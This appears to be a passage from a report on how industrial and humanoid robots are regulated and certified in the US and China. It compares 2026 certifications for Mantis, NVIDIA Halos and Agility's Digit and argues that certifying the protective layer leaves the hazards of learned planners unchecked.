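American law makes employers responsible for much of industrial robot safety. Under the general duty clause of the federal workplace safety law, employers must keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm, and other federal rules cover matters such as machine guards. Industrial robots need no general federal approval before sale. The national robot standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, follows ISO 10218, and employers can use it to show they took reasonable care. Injured people can also sue manufacturers under state law. None of these laws or standards specifically requires anyone to test a learned planner or to write down what it assumes about the controller.

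In 2026 China introduced HEIS 2026, a standards system for humanoid robots. It reportedly separates a robot's "brain", which perceives and plans, from its "cerebellum", which controls movement. This is close to the division between planner and controller in the storeroom humanoid. Robot Today, a trade site, calls HEIS 2026 the only complete national standard specifically for humanoids. The site also says that certification covers the workspace in North America and the robot's intelligence under HEIS 2026.

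This contrast may be too strong. In China, a standards system is normally a plan that includes future standards as well as existing ones, and manufacturers can't test robots against standards that haven't been written. Most Chinese national standards are also voluntary. Standards for the "brain" could still give integrators common tests for planners. But good results for the brain and the cerebellum separately wouldn't show that they work together, just as separate qualification didn't protect Ariane 501.

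### What current certificates cover

Company announcements often mention certified parts, inspected designs and future plans together. The table separates them for two 2026 announcements, based on the companies' own claims.

| Product | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis MR-1 robot arm | Certified by SGS Fimko | The arm, to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1 |
| NVIDIA Halos Core, an operating system for safety software | Certified to automotive standards, according to NVIDIA; early access for robots | The software platform |
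| NVIDIA's example of a forklift that loads trailers | TÜV Rheinland inspected the safety concept | One design that uses cameras in the building |
| Agility's humanoid, Digit | Inspection by NVIDIA's laboratory; final third-party certification still to come | Safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity |

Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces what the company calls the first certified high-speed industrial arm that works without a fence. The arm detects nearby objects and adjusts its speed, and Mantis says all the arm's safety features meet performance level d. The certificate is for Part 1 of ISO 10218, so it covers the arm but not the finished application. Mantis doesn't claim certification for a planner.

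The arm can move at up to 10 metres per second and carry 5 kilograms. If a planner opened the gripper while the arm was moving an object horizontally at that speed, a metre above the floor, the object would fly about 4.5 metres before landing. A 5-kilogram object would have as much energy as if it had been dropped from 5 metres. Slowing the arm when someone comes close doesn't protect a person standing 4 metres away if the arm hasn't detected them. A rule that keeps the gripper closed above a low speed would prevent this, but the rule is specific to the gripper and the application, so the integrator has to add it.

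NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics, announced in June 2026, is a set of hardware and software for building safety functions. Its main computer runs AI models, while a physically separate section with its own power and clock runs the safety logic. This separation is a sensible way to keep a planner's crash from disabling the safety logic. NVIDIA states that its robotics middleware, the software that connects a robot's programs, is not yet available for safety applications.

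NVIDIA's accredited inspection laboratory first checks whether a robot maker has integrated the Halos parts correctly and issues an inspection certificate. The robot maker then takes this certificate to an independent body such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the complete system. NVIDIA says this saves time because nobody has to reassess the platform from scratch. But NVIDIA also sells the platform, so a buyer shouldn't accept its laboratory's certificate as a substitute for the independent one.

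Agility is building NVIDIA's computer and Halos software into Digit's system for detecting people. It is also using the laboratory to check Digit against standards including IEC 61508 (the general functional safety standard), ISO 13849 and TR 5469. This work concerns how Digit protects people nearby. NVIDIA's announcement doesn't mention an assessment of whether Digit chooses safe tasks.

The forklift example shows how a learned model can take on a safety function almost unnoticed. Inside a trailer, a forklift's sensors may mistake the walls for obstacles and keep stopping it. NVIDIA's design uses cameras in the building to check that nobody is in the loading area, then temporarily mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. If someone enters, it turns the safety system back on. A second program checks for blocked cameras and unfamiliar conditions, such as dim light, and also turns the safety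 system back on if it finds either.

This could make loading much faster. But if the cameras miss a worker, the forklift keeps driving with its own protection switched off, as Uber's test car did in Tempe. The learned detector is therefore part of the safety function, and the integrator needs to know how often it misses people. NVIDIA's software discards messages that arrive too late, so the integrator also has to check that the protection comes back on even if the message reporting that somebody has entered is late.

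### Whether certifying the protective layer is enough

Companies have good reasons to certify only the arm, the scanner or the monitor. Nobody can currently show that a general-purpose planner meets performance level d, and a certificate for one might be out of date after the next update. A certified protective layer can stay the same while the planner changes. Gerry Vannuffelen, chief executive of Mantis, makes the related commercial argument that the bottleneck for AI robots is safety, not intelligence.

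For collisions, this argument is convincing, as long as the certificate covers the stopping distances, loads and commands that occur in the finished application. It doesn't work for dangers the protective layer can't detect. A certified arm can hand someone scissors blades first, and ISO 13849 doesn't require its controller to reject instructions based on their meaning. A buyer who hears that a robot is "certified" may reasonably think that someone other than the manufacturer has checked for such dangers, but often only the manufacturer has.

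Certifying planners that pass a test of semantic safety could mislead buyers, because today's tests are small and cover only hazards that their designers thought of. It would be more useful for an independent assessor to review each hazard that the protective layer doesn't cover and how the integrator deals with it. If the integrator uses a locked cabinet or a keep-out zone, the assessor can test it without trusting the planner, and the result remains valid when the planner changes. If the integrator relies only on the planner refusing unsafe instructions, the assessor should ask for evidence in proportion to the possible injury. Where that injury is serious, the integrator usually won't have enough evidence and will have to remove the task or add a physical safeguard.
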